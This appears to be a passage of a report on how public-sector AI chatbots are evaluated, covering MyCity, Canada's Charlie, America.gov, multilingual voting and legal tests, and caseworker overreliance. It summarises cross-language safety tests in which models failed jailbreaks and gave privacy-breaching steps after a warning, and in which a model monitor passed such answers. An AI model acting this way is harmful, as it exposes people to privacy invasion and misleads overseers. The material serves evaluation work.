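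Yet the technology office that ran the chatbot said it was more than 95 percent accurate. The auditors recalculated the rate for August 2025 and got between 84.8 and 92.7 percent. The office had divided by the number of prompts recorded in its reports instead of the number of questions people had asked. For example, if users asked 1,000 questions, the reports recorded 920 of them, and 880 answers were accurate, the rate would be 95.7 percent by the office's method and 88 percent by the auditors'. The office also left out responses it had classed as having "room for improvement".

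The auditors and the office also disagreed about user feedback. In July and August 2025, 70 people rated an answer, and the auditors counted 50 of them, or 71 percent, as unhappy. The office claimed that negative feedback was around 2.25 percent, which is roughly 50 divided by the more than 2,200 questions asked in those months. That calculation treats everyone who gave no rating as satisfied. The auditors' 71 percent is not an error rate either, because annoyed users are more likely to rate an answer.

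The next mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), a member of his transition team had suggested closing it after reading the news coverage. The city had taken it down by 4 February 2026.

The 90 percent that GDS reports for GOV.UK Chat falls within the auditors' range for MyCity, but this doesn't show that the two chatbots were equally good. GDS fails an answer that leaves part of the question unanswered, while the New York rate depended on the city's own marking of each answer, which was apparently more generous.

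### Canada's tax chatbot

In 2025 the Office of the Auditor General of Canada tested Charlie, the tax agency's chatbot, with six questions, two each on individual taxes, benefits and business taxes. Its report, *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), found that Charlie answered two accurately, while other publicly available AI tools answered five accurately.

Six questions are too few to support a percentage. If they were chosen at random, two right answers would be compatible with a true accuracy of about 4 to 78 percent, and five right answers with 36 to nearly 100 percent. A gap of three questions could easily be due to chance.

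The result also has little to do with how language models fail. CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025) describes the version of Charlie that the auditors tested as rule-based, unlike generative AI. The tools that did better write their own answers. iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (2025) reports that the agency had spent more than C$18 million on Charlie since the 2018–19 fiscal year, mostly on salaries, and that the chatbot had received over 18 million questions.

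The Canada Revenue Agency upgraded its chatbot, Charlie, to a generative version in November 2025, a month after the audit came out. The agency told members of parliament that the number of web pages behind the generative chatbot would grow from 6,000 to over 18,000 (*Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)*, 2025). According to RSM Canada, an accounting and advisory firm, the new version was reportedly 90 percent accurate in tests before its release.

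Canada has also piloted a wider service called AI Answers, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with separate prompts for ten institutions, including the tax agency. The Government of Canada (2025) reports accuracy of 94, 95 and 96.7 percent in three successive trials. The trials included 7,851 questions, and experts evaluated 30 percent of them. Accuracy held up as the service expanded to more of the government's site, which is encouraging because a chatbot that works on a few familiar topics may do worse on others.

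### America.gov's changing answers

The White House launched the chatbot America.gov on 29 September 2026. It bases its answers on official government sources and is not yet connected to agencies' services, according to *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026). *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) reports that on its first day the chatbot contradicted President Trump on the 2020 election, climate change and term limits, and then stopped answering some political questions.

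The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) describes one of the changes in detail. On 29 September, when asked about widespread fraud in the 2020 election, the chatbot replied that official assessments had found none large enough to change the outcome. A day later it answered the same question with "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections." It still contradicted the president's claim that inflation under his predecessor was the worst ever, citing official price statistics.

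The public evidence does not clearly support the obvious explanation, that officials changed the chatbot's instructions. According to the headline on Weissert's article, the White House made the chatbot stop, and according to Legum's subtitle, it was censored. In *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, Lotz (2026) reports that the chatbot refused to answer at about 9:15 on the morning after the launch, while it told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden had won. By late that afternoon, it was again giving Lotz answers like those of the first day. The response could also depend on whether a user asked who won or what federal sources say about who won.

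David Nesting, a former federal technology official, gave Lotz innocent explanations. A question about an election may be close to the limit of what the model treats as political, so the model may answer it or refuse at random. The service also uses two models, Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok, which may handle such questions differently. America.gov can also store an answer and reuse it for up to two hours, so one chance refusal could reach many people, and several journalists comparing notes might all have seen the same stored reply. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads an AI evaluation foundation, agreed that chance might be the cause, but said the guardrails could also be steering answers towards what the president or his party wants.

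Testers could have narrowed down the cause by asking the election question 20 times an hour from different places, varying the wording slightly to avoid stored answers. If the question was borderline, the mix of answers and refusals would have stayed fairly steady, whereas a new instruction would have changed it suddenly. Even then, only the operator's records could show who had changed what. The White House said only that the site would continue to be updated.

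Gounder (2026), a doctor and epidemiologist, asked America.gov 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects for CBS News (*I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*), and found that it got some things right and others wrong. The government promises that America.gov answers only from official sources, and its health answers cite agencies that report to Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a prominent critic of vaccines. If an official page contradicts the medical evidence, a chatbot that repeats it faithfully works as its operator intended but still misinforms the patient.

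GOV.UK Chat's accuracy score has the same limit, because it measures whether answers are consistent with GOV.UK. This seldom matters for tax, where official guidance is usually the best available account of the rules. It matters much more in medicine, where a doctor can check the government's claims against independent research.

The next version of America.gov, due in early 2027, is meant to let people complete forms and applications, such as those for Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. At present, a person who gets an unexplained refusal can try again later, but someone applying for insurance near a deadline might not be able to.

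### What each kind of tester can find out

| Service | Who scored it | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOV.UK Chat | Operator | 90% accurate | Combines false and incomplete answers |
| AI Answers | Operator | 96.7% accurate in the latest trial | Experts evaluated 30% of questions |
| MyCity | Operator | Over 95% accurate | Divided by too few questions |
| MyCity | City auditors | 84.8% to 92.7% in August 2025 | Relied on the operator's marking |
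| Rule-based Charlie | National auditors | 2 of 6 accurate | Very few questions |

Only operators have the complete logs, so only they know what people asked, how often the chatbot declined to answer, and how results changed after an update. Their pilots are therefore the best source for an overall failure rate, and the only practical source for rare events such as jailbreak attempts. But operators choose how to mark answers, which period to cover and which figures to publish, and they have usually promised others that the project will succeed.

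The Canadian audit shows that an organisation can be too lenient when it marks its own answers, though the evidence concerns telephone staff. The tax agency's evaluators had rated every business tax call in one sample as accurate and complete. When the auditors reviewed the same evaluations, they rated 90 percent of the calls as accurate and only 50 percent as complete. If an operator's staff marked chatbot answers this leniently, they would mainly miss incomplete answers, which GDS often finds.

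Auditors can demand an operator's internal reports and redo the calculations, which is how New York's auditors corrected the 95 percent figure. An outsider could not have found that error just by typing questions into the chatbot. However, audits are slow, and chatbots are often a small part of them. New York's auditors reported just over a month before the city closed its chatbot, and Canada's tested a version that the agency was about to replace.

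Journalists can test a service within hours of its launch, without permission, and they choose questions where a wrong answer would hurt someone. A landlord who acted on MyCity's answer could have illegally locked out a family. One such answer shows that a chatbot can make a serious error, and in New York, press reports had more influence on the decision to close the service than the operator's weekly figures. But journalists look for failures and publish the striking ones, so the share of wrong answers in their articles can't be used to estimate the share that ordinary users receive.

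### The comparison with helplines

Defenders of government chatbots counter that people make mistakes too, which is a strong argument. A chatbot should be compared with the helpline that a citizen would otherwise have to call. A chatbot that gives one inadequate answer in ten may still be an improvement if the helpline's advisers do worse or nobody answers the phone.

In the 2024–25 fiscal year, only 18 percent of calls to Canada's tax agency reached an agent within 15 minutes, and the average wait was 31 minutes. The phone system sent another 8.6 million calls to automated services without offering the caller an agent. By comparison, GOV.UK Chat answers in about 11 seconds at any time of day.

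The auditors also tested the accuracy of the agents' answers. They made 167 calls with general questions and separately reviewed a sample of 153 recorded calls from the public. The table shows the share of accurate responses.

| Subject | Auditors' test calls | Recorded calls, general questions | Recorded calls, questions about the caller's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 50% | 93% |
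| Benefits | 56% | 89% | 98% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 80% | 71% |

Human advice looked very poor in the test calls, but agents averaged 42 percent when the three subjects were weighted equally, compared with Charlie's 33 percent. Auditor General Karen Hogan told reporters, in remarks quoted by CJME, that Charlie was a little more accurate than asking an agent about personal taxes. Her figures are correct, but they compare the agents' score on personal taxes with Charlie's score on all three subjects, which included only two questions about individual taxes.

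The agents also did much better on real calls than on the auditors' calls. One likely reason is that the public's general questions are easier, since they include requests for another department's contact details. About a fifth of calls were general, so each percentage for general questions may rest on only about ten calls. Still, comparing a chatbot's 90 percent with the agents' 17 percent is selective. The 90 percent comes from questions that the public asked in a pilot, so the recorded calls are a closer match. On those calls, the agents' 89 percent on benefits questions is about the same as the chatbot's score.

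Around 80 percent of the recorded calls were about the caller's own account, which these chatbots don't handle. On those calls, the agents were right between 71 and 98 percent of the time. GOV.UK Chat has no access to personal records, and GDS found that some pilot users wanted an adviser with that access. A chatbot that works only from guidance can't tell the caterer whether the tax office has received her objection.

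The comparison with helplines is therefore fair for general questions, where a good chatbot is better than a long wait on hold, but it does not excuse a bad chatbot. MyCity's users could have called the city instead, and nothing suggests that its staff were telling landlords to lock out their tenants. A badly trained agent misinforms only the people who reach that agent, while a faulty retrieval step can mislead everyone who asks the same question until somebody fixes it. But that one repair then helps everyone, whereas the Canadian agency's quality reviews led to less than half an hour of coaching per agent each year.

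An auditor could easily compare the helpline and the chatbot directly by asking both the same general questions and having experts mark the answers without knowing which source gave them. About 160 questions to each would usually be enough to detect a difference of 15 percentage points. The Canadian auditors put questions to both in 2025, but asked the chatbot only six.

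## Tests with translated, reworded and misleading inputs

A chatbot can be accurate on average and still give much worse answers to people who ask in another language, use unofficial words or start from a mistaken belief. Testers need to distinguish four situations. The caterer might ask a public chatbot about her van in Portuguese. She might write to the tax office in Portuguese, where software translates her letter before a model or an officer reads it. She might ask in English but misspell "mileage" or call the van her "work motor". Or she might ask a question with a false premise, such as how to claim a van allowance that does not exist. Changing the language or wording should not change the answer, and a translation should keep the letter's legal meaning. If the question has a false premise, a good answer has to correct it.

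### English and Spanish questions about voting

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on how chatbots handle questions in another language. The report, published in September by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation and extremism, tested six chatbots on voting in ten US states. For each state, the researchers wrote 15 ordinary questions, such as whether a voter needs ID, and five leading questions about disputed claims. They asked every chatbot each question once in English and once in Spanish, with web search available, and collected 2,400 responses.

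An answer to an ordinary question passed only if it was correct, up to date and complete enough for a voter to act on. Analysts marked the answers against official sources, after a language model had looked for possible errors. In English 71 percent passed, and in Spanish 55 percent, a gap of 16 percentage points. (One passage of the report gives the gap as 14 points, which doesn't match these two figures.)

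| Chatbot | Passed in English | Passed in Spanish | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 82% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | under 64% | over 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 50% | 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% | 40% | 23 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 38% | 23 |

Incomplete answers account for nearly two thirds of the drop. The share of answers that were wrong or out of date also rose, from 12 to 18 percent. On whether people could vote by mail, 42 percent of the Spanish answers passed, 35 points lower than in English. The Spanish answers were about as long as the English ones, so a reader could not have told from their length that a deadline or an exception was missing.

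The researchers wrote each question for one state, so the law and the right answer are the same in both languages and can't explain the gap. A more likely cause is that the chatbots sometimes answered without searching. Among answers to the ordinary questions that had no sources, only a third were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were. On the leading questions, about one in six Spanish answers had no linked sources, compared with 3 percent in English. If the ordinary questions had a similar split, an operator could close part of the gap by making the model search every time. Literal translation caused other errors, such as confusing polling places with county election offices.

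The gap is less certain for any one chatbot. GPT-5.5's drop of seven points comes from 11 of 150 questions, and a chatbot may answer the same question differently on another try. The researchers chose states with recent rule changes or disputes, so the scores are probably lower than they would be for the whole country. They tested five of the six chatbots through the developer interface, not the app that voters use. None of the six was a government service. A government chatbot that always searches official pages might do better in Spanish, unless those pages exist only in English.

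### Legal questions in several languages

*Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (Ioannou, Shiamishis and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini and Llama models in 15 languages. It reports that accuracy was often below 50 percent on law exam questions but over 70 percent on the general language task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

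None of the seven datasets in this comparison includes all 15 languages. The exam questions, for example, come from *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark on Swiss, European and international law that has questions only in English and German. On the general task, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 73 percent in English and Spanish but 56 percent in Thai.

The models were also small or old by 2025 standards. The two Llama models had 3 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and Gemini 1.5 Flash dates from 2024. Its successor did much better on the multiple-choice exam questions, especially in English.

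| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| English questions | 48% | 74% |
| German questions | 40% | 51% |
| Gap in points | 8 | 23 |

The newer model improved in both languages, but the gap between them almost tripled. An office can't assume that an upgrade will help speakers of other languages as much as it helps English speakers. Some of the gap may come from the exams, because real exam questions in two languages may not be equally hard.

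Accuracy was sometimes higher in other languages than in English. When Gemini 1.5 Flash judged whether clauses in online contracts were fair, it was right 52 percent of the time in Polish and 44 percent in English. Answers in English were usually more consistent when the researchers repeated a question, but consistent answers can be wrong. The smaller Llama model was very consistent in Thai because it chose the same label nearly every time, and its accuracy was 34 percent on a task where guessing would get 33 percent.

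Newer models can recall far more law. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gave models the same facts and asked for the legal outcome in China, California and Germany. In one example, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. In China the contract may depend on a guardian's approval, in California the minor may be able to cancel it, and in Germany it may need a parent's consent. On questions about one named jurisdiction, GPT-5.6 was right 99.6 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 98.3 percent. But when the models had to match a set of conclusions to the three jurisdictions, GPT-5.6 matched them all correctly only 43.7 percent of the time, and Opus 4.8 86.9 percent.

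CrossLex tests knowledge of different legal systems, not languages, but a model that confuses legal systems could give the caterer Portugal's rules because she writes in Portuguese. The exact scores should be treated with some caution because Yang and colleagues kept only questions on which three models agreed, which probably removed many hard ones. One of the three was GPT-5.5, so it is odd that GPT-5.6 failed more than half of the matching questions. The answer format may be part of the reason. Still, models scored high on single jurisdictions, so naming the country and its law in the system prompt may be an easy precaution.

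### Safeguards outside English

A chatbot also has to refuse what its operator forbids, whatever language the user writes in. In 2025, AI safety institutes and other government bodies from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and elsewhere tested two open models in ten languages, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime (which includes tax evasion) and jailbreaks. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human markers accepted 85 percent of one model's responses and 74 percent of the other's. Results in most languages were slightly worse than in English, and none were worse by more than about 10 to 15 percent.

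The models were weakest at resisting jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of the jailbreak prompts acceptably. These results may not predict how a model would perform in a public service, because the testers put the operator's rules in the same message as the attack instead of in a separate system prompt.

Privacy was an exception to the general pattern. English scored about 8 points below the best language on one model and 14 points below it on the other. English responses often began with a warning and then helped anyway. When a user asked how to discreetly find someone's home address from an IP address (the number that identifies a device online), the response called this a breach of privacy and then outlined how to do it.

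The institutes also had a language model mark the responses. It disagreed with the human markers on 18.9 percent of the Japanese responses and 15 percent of the Telugu ones, most often because it accepted responses that began with a warning but then gave harmful details. An office that uses one model to monitor another would therefore need to check the monitor in each language.

A later exercise tested agents on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks included planted instructions. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that agents were slightly safer in English overall, passing about 40 percent of tasks. But this held for only one of the two models, and there was no consistent ranking of languages. A failure was not necessarily dangerous, because an agent could also fail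 by refusing a harmless task or using a tool incorrectly. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) lists this July 2025 exercise as the institutes' latest published one, so their published results do not cover the models of 2026.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) gives a more recent figure, though for an old and small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The model produced no unsafe responses to 75 harmful requests in English, but 35 unsafe responses to 375 requests (9.3 percent) in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. With only 75 English requests, the true English rate could be as high as about 4 percent, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. A small guardrail model classified the responses as safe or unsafe, and if it makes more mistakes in Yoruba than in English, some of the difference could come from those mistakes.

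The same paper cites research in which guardrails built mainly for English performed much worse on prompts adapted to African languages. A guardrail can fail by missing an attack or by blocking a legitimate question. The operator may notice neither, since a missed attack raises no alert and a person who gets no answer may leave. GOV.UK Chat's record of blocking 508 jailbreak attempts would not reveal a weakness in other languages if nearly all the attempts were in English.

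### When software translates a document first

An officer who reads a translated letter often can't read the original, and the person who wrote it may never see the translation. By contrast, someone who asks a chatbot a question in Spanish can at least read the answer.

*AA v SOSHD* (Lee, 2026) describes a British immigration tribunal's ruling of 5 October 2026 in the case of a man whose claim for protection the government had refused. A witness known as YR had supplied a letter supporting him. According to the letter, YR had known the man through political activity in Egypt, and the man was considered one of the "distinguished" members of the Muslim Brotherhood.

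The judge noticed that the letter ended with a strange offer to adapt the text to a formal affidavit format or to more neutral wording, as a chatbot might after finishing a task. YR had first told the tribunal that his daughter had translated the letter. When the judge asked about AI, he explained that he had written it in Arabic, used ChatGPT to translate it, and asked his daughter to compare the two versions. The judge thought it unfortunate that the man's solicitors had filed the letter without noticing the offer.

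Nobody alleged a mistranslation, and the lawyer opposing the appeal did not argue that using ChatGPT weakened the evidence. He objected that YR described more political involvement than the man himself did. If the Arabic had meant only "active" or "well known", translating it as "distinguished" would have made two consistent accounts look inconsistent. The daughter's comparison was a sensible check, but she was not independent because she was related to the witness.

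The tribunal learned that ChatGPT had translated the letter only because ChatGPT's closing offer was still in the text. The case shows that machine-translated evidence reaches tribunals, but not how often it does or how often it contains mistakes.

An office can measure the errors in its machine translations by having human translators check a random sample of letters against the originals and count separately the errors that change a date, an amount, a denial or the writer's request. A general quality score averages over the whole text, so a fluent page that omits one "not" could still score well. In individual cases, a translator could check only the sentences on which the decision depends. For the caterer, these might be the sentence that objects to the assessment and the two or three about who drives the van. Checking those would take minutes, compared with days for all forty pages.

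### The same question in different words

Spelling mistakes seem to do little harm, at least in English. Ioannou and colleagues inserted random characters into the law exam questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash's multiple-choice score did not change in English and fell by four points in German. Its score on open questions, which another model marked out of 5, fell by 0.12 points in English and 0.43 in German. Spelling mistakes in a letter may therefore be a bigger problem for people who don't write in English.

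Replacing whole words hurt performance more. On a simple reading test, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score in English fell from 4.94 to 3.88 out of 5 after software replaced about 30 percent of the words. This drop probably overstates the effect of rewording. The software is meant to choose words with similar meanings, but it picks them by how well they fit the sentence, so it can change the meaning. For example, if it replaces "deductible" with "taxable" in "this expense is deductible", a changed answer may be correct.

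The operator's wording can affect accuracy more than the citizen's. In the test on unfair contract clauses, Ioannou and colleagues first gave Gemini 1.5 Flash a plain instruction, then told it to consider only a clause's legal effect and not to hesitate to choose a strong label. Accuracy rose from 44 to 66 percent in English and from 52 to 65 percent in Polish, so Polish was no longer ahead. An office that has compared languages should therefore repeat the comparison when it changes the system prompt.

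An answer can also depend on whether someone asks about a rule directly. Utah asks people who vote by mail to write four digits of an ID number on the ballot, but in 2026 officials can still count a ballot without the digits if the signature matches. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature. Only 9 of the 36 answers to three broader questions about voting by mail mentioned the digits, and only four of those nine explained that a signature could be enough.

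The questions in the Utah example do not mean the same thing, so the model was right to give different answers. But a person who doesn't know that a rule exists can only ask the broad question. An accuracy test made up of precise questions from staff who know the rules would miss this problem. With New York's MyCity chatbot, even reordering the words of a question could change the answer.

### False claims in the question

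A false statement usually does more harm than informal wording. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (Zhao and Yang, July 2026) compared the two. Zhao and Yang gave four small models 100 questions from each of three health datasets in three versions: the original, one with everyday words in place of medical terms, and one that began with a false health claim. They told the models that the claim lacked support.

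| Model | Original | Everyday terms | False claim added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.7% | 68.0% | 67.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 57.7% | 55.0% | 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.0% | 58.7% | 54.0% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 66.0% | 66.0% | 58.0% |
| Average | 63.4% | 61.9% | 56.2% |

On average, the false claims lowered accuracy by 7.2 percentage points and the everyday terms lowered it by 1.4. The larger drop means about one extra error in every 14 questions, despite the warning. This suggests that labelling a false statement in a taxpayer's letter as unverified is not enough to stop it from causing errors.

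The size of the effect is uncertain. Zhao and Yang write that the confidence intervals with and without false claims do not overlap, but in their figures this is true only of Mistral. They also matched claims to questions by shared words, so some claims had little to do with the question. For example, a claim about admission to intensive care preceded a question about survival after lung cancer surgery, and three models changed their answer from "yes" to "maybe". These models may have been distracted by irrelevant text rather than persuaded by a falsehood. Adding true but irrelevant sentences to the same questions would have helped separate these explanations.

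The everyday version was also a mild test. Software replaced medical terms that were on a list and left the rest of the question unchanged. Real patients may leave out the important symptom or describe three problems at once.

The chatbots in the voting study handled false claims much better than the models in the health study. When asked leading questions, they rejected the misleading claim in 91 percent of their English answers and 89 percent of their Spanish ones. They agreed with it in only 4 of 300 English answers and 7 of 300 Spanish ones. They were much stronger models, could search the web, and could explain what was wrong with the question instead of having to choose a label. A language model graded the answers, and analysts checked 5 percent of its grades.

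Some of the language gap remained. The chatbots referred people to official sources in 81 percent of the English answers but 69 percent of the Spanish ones. They also introduced new false claims about twice as often in Spanish, though rarely in either language.

Rejecting the user's claim is not always right. Five of the six chatbots failed to refute a question about "ballot harvesting" (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina. But one of the study's questions on this subject concerned a 2018 congressional election that did involve illegal ballot collection, and the state ordered a new election. A chatbot that rejected every suggestion of fraud would score well on such a test and still mislead people about that election.

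Election claims are also unusually easy to check because journalists and officials have published so many corrections. De la Fuente and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to local or little-known claims. If the caterer asks how to claim a van allowance that does not exist, there is probably no web page correcting the mistake. The model has to infer from the absence of any rule that there is no such allowance. The older general models that Dahl and colleagues tested on legal questions often accepted false premises instead.

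### What a translated test misses

Most tests in other languages start with English questions, because translating them is cheaper than writing new ones and makes the scores easier to compare. But a translated question is still based on the law of the place where the original was written. A Portuguese version of an American tax benchmark would test whether a model can explain American tax in Portuguese, not whether it gives the caterer the rules of the country where she now lives.

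The safety institutes had this problem in their joint test. Canada's team translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the responses from the perspective of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some requests that the test treated as misuse were not misuse under Canadian law. A model that answered them helpfully could therefore have failed the test for giving a correct answer.

People also mix languages more than benchmarks do. The caterer might write in Portuguese but use the English names of tax forms, as printed on the forms she received. The institutes' translated prompts included some mixtures by accident, such as English names in sentences in other languages. The models also mixed languages in their replies, in every language except English and French. When asked in Telugu about a man's family in Yokohama, one model replied with nonsense in Telugu, then an English passage about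 a Hollywood actress. A program that checks only for forbidden content might count this reply as safe.

Finally, the translation may be wrong. Canada's team found that machine translation into Cantonese needed heavy editing because the software kept confusing it with Mandarin. In the test of agents, translators sometimes changed a name in the task but not in the tool the agent had to use. If the task is to find the records of "Garagem Central" but the simulated database lists "Central Garage", the agent finds nothing and fails, so the translator's mistake lowers the agent's score. Seah and colleagues checked translations by hand but could not test every translated tool, which is one reason to be cautious about the differences they found between languages.

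Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each language and culture, and ideally rewriting them. This makes the questions more realistic but makes scores harder to compare across languages, because a lower score in Telugu might only mean that the Telugu questions were more difficult. The voting study partly avoided this trade-off by asking about the same state's law in both languages, although its Spanish questions were translated from English.

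A tax office could improve on that by starting from real letters and questions in Portuguese, with personal details removed. These would keep the mixed vocabulary and missing details of what people actually write. A professional translator would put them into English, and the office would test its system on both versions, which would have the same correct answer. The office would need people to mark the answers who know both Portuguese and the local tax law, and in many places they may be harder to find than the questions.

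## Experiments with the staff who check the model's answers

Most rules on AI in government rely on a person to catch the model's errors. The US federal judiciary's interim guidance, which the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) discusses, recommends that users independently verify everything an AI system produces. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, analysed the AI rules of New York's courts and found that they require careful review but leave judges to improvise their own tests.

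The officials who signed decisions citing invented cases were supposed to check them, but court rulings can't establish how often such checks work. Researchers can measure this in experiments because they know which answers are wrong.

### Caseworkers and food assistance

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits who help people apply for benefits. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP, the federal food assistance programme. The researchers based the questions on errors that auditors had found in real cases. One question was whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, a deduction the rules allow for older or disabled people but not for other adults.

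Thirty-one caseworkers worked without help, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. To control how many suggestions were wrong, the researchers generated them in advance and had experts check them. They set ten levels of accuracy, from 53 percent (21 wrong suggestions out of 45) to 100 percent.

Caseworkers without help answered 49 percent of the questions correctly, while guessing would have given 20 to 25 percent. With suggestions that were 96 to 100 percent accurate, caseworkers got 76 percent right, a gain of 27 percentage points. The gain fell to 24 points with suggestions that were 80 to 93 percent accurate, and to 8 points with the least accurate ones. The suggestions saved almost no time, since the typical question took 37 seconds with them and 38 without.

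These averages combine right and wrong suggestions. The next table shows the share of correct answers for each, using the 35 questions that at least some caseworkers saw with a wrong suggestion.

| Questions | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |
| All 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% |

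The last column shows overreliance. On easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy from 75 to 30 percent. Gosciak and colleagues describe this as a loss of about two thirds, although the figures give 60 percent. There were only four easy questions, too few for a precise estimate, but accuracy on the 11 medium questions fell by nearly the same proportion. In a tax office, an officer who knows that a trader can deduct the business share of a van's cost might still approve a draft that allows the caterer no deduction.

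The caseworkers also made the opposite error, underreliance. Those who received only correct suggestions answered 65 percent of the hard questions correctly, when copying every suggestion would have given them 100 percent. The caseworkers' accuracy began to lag behind the chatbot's when the chatbot reached around 80 percent accuracy, and the gap was largest when it exceeded 90 percent. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau".

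Both errors probably happened because the caseworkers could not tell good suggestions from bad ones. How accurate they thought the chatbot was had almost no correlation (0.04) with how accurate it really was. They reported following about 70 percent of the suggestions, and their agreement with good and bad chatbots did not differ significantly. Years of experience made little difference to their scores.

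### Why a more accurate model does not remove either error

Suppose staff answer 1,000 questions like these 35, and their accuracy after right and wrong suggestions stays at the rates in the table's last row. Without help, they would get 620 wrong.

| Model's accuracy | Wrong answers after a right suggestion | Wrong answers after a wrong suggestion | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 217 | 163 | 380 |
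| 98% | 266 | 16 | 282 |
| 100% | 271 | 0 | 271 |

Improving the model's accuracy from 80 to 98 percent prevents about 100 errors. But staff are no better at spotting the wrong suggestions that remain, and they reject more right ones because there are more to reject. Real staff might come to trust a good model over several months. They would then reject fewer right suggestions, but the last few wrong ones could be even harder to catch.

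Telling staff to trust the model more, or to trust it less, therefore reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Gosciak and colleagues note that warnings may also lower trust in accurate suggestions. An office has to help its staff judge each suggestion separately.

An office can also choose which questions to use a model for. By the same calculation, suggestions improved accuracy on hard questions if more than about 17 percent of the suggestions were right, but on easy questions more than 81 percent had to be right. Models, like staff, usually do better on easy questions, but an office still has less to gain and more to lose from offering suggestions on matters its staff already know.

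### From caseworkers to deciding officials

A tax officer's work differs from this experiment in several ways. The caseworkers chose from four or five answers, so they always saw the right one. An officer who reads a draft decision sees only the model's answer, which might make overreliance worse. But the experiment used the most plausible wrong suggestions the researchers could obtain, so overreliance might be less severe in an officer's work.

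The researchers asked the caseworkers not to use Google or other tools, and the suggestions didn't cite the rules, so an officer with the manual open should catch more errors. An official who works on one programme all day may also know its rules better than the caseworkers, who advise people on a dozen or more programmes and don't decide claims. About 37 percent of the caseworkers failed an attention check, but the results were similar without them, and distraction is normal in the job.

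*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with eight officials who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. The officials worked on past claims, alternating between weeks with and without a language model. The model drafted questions to send to the worker or the former employer, such as what happened in an argument with a manager. The officials produced 788 sets of questions in total.

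When staff had the model, they used its draft unedited 22 percent of the time and discarded almost all of it only 1 percent of the time. Quality reviewers, who did not know how each version had been written, clearly preferred the edited drafts to the model's own. Magesh and colleagues found no evidence that staff relied on the model too much or too little.

This is encouraging, but the test was less demanding. The researchers did not plant errors, so nobody knows how many serious ones the officials would have missed. A poor question to a claimant is also easier to correct than an invented ruling in a signed decision. The model did not improve speed or quality overall, because the officials spent the time it saved on editing. All eight still called it useful, so an office can't rely on staff opinion to judge whether a tool improves their work.

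Other research suggests that judges may tend to rely too little on AI. Dyevre's *Man and Machine* (2026) reviewed studies of AI aids for judges, mainly scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and found at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. But a score is easier to ignore than a finished draft, because the judge still has to write the decision.

### Showing reviewers the source

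*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides the remedies for overreliance into those that get people to weigh the evidence themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the system is. An officer who knows only that a model is 90 percent accurate can't tell whether the draft on the screen is among the 10 percent that are wrong, but can find out by checking the evidence.

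*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on debt cases in Los Angeles. When a debtor doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the creditor can ask for judgment by default, and court staff have about four minutes per case to check whether the papers meet the legal requirements. The researchers examined 92 such requests and found six with defects that should have prevented judgment, but the court had rejected none of them.

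The researchers built an assistant that recommends whether each requirement is met and shows the passages it relies on, highlighted in the original documents. Before the model writes its recommendation, ordinary software confirms that each quotation is in the file. Sixty-six law students then reviewed 12 cases each, some with the assistant and some without.

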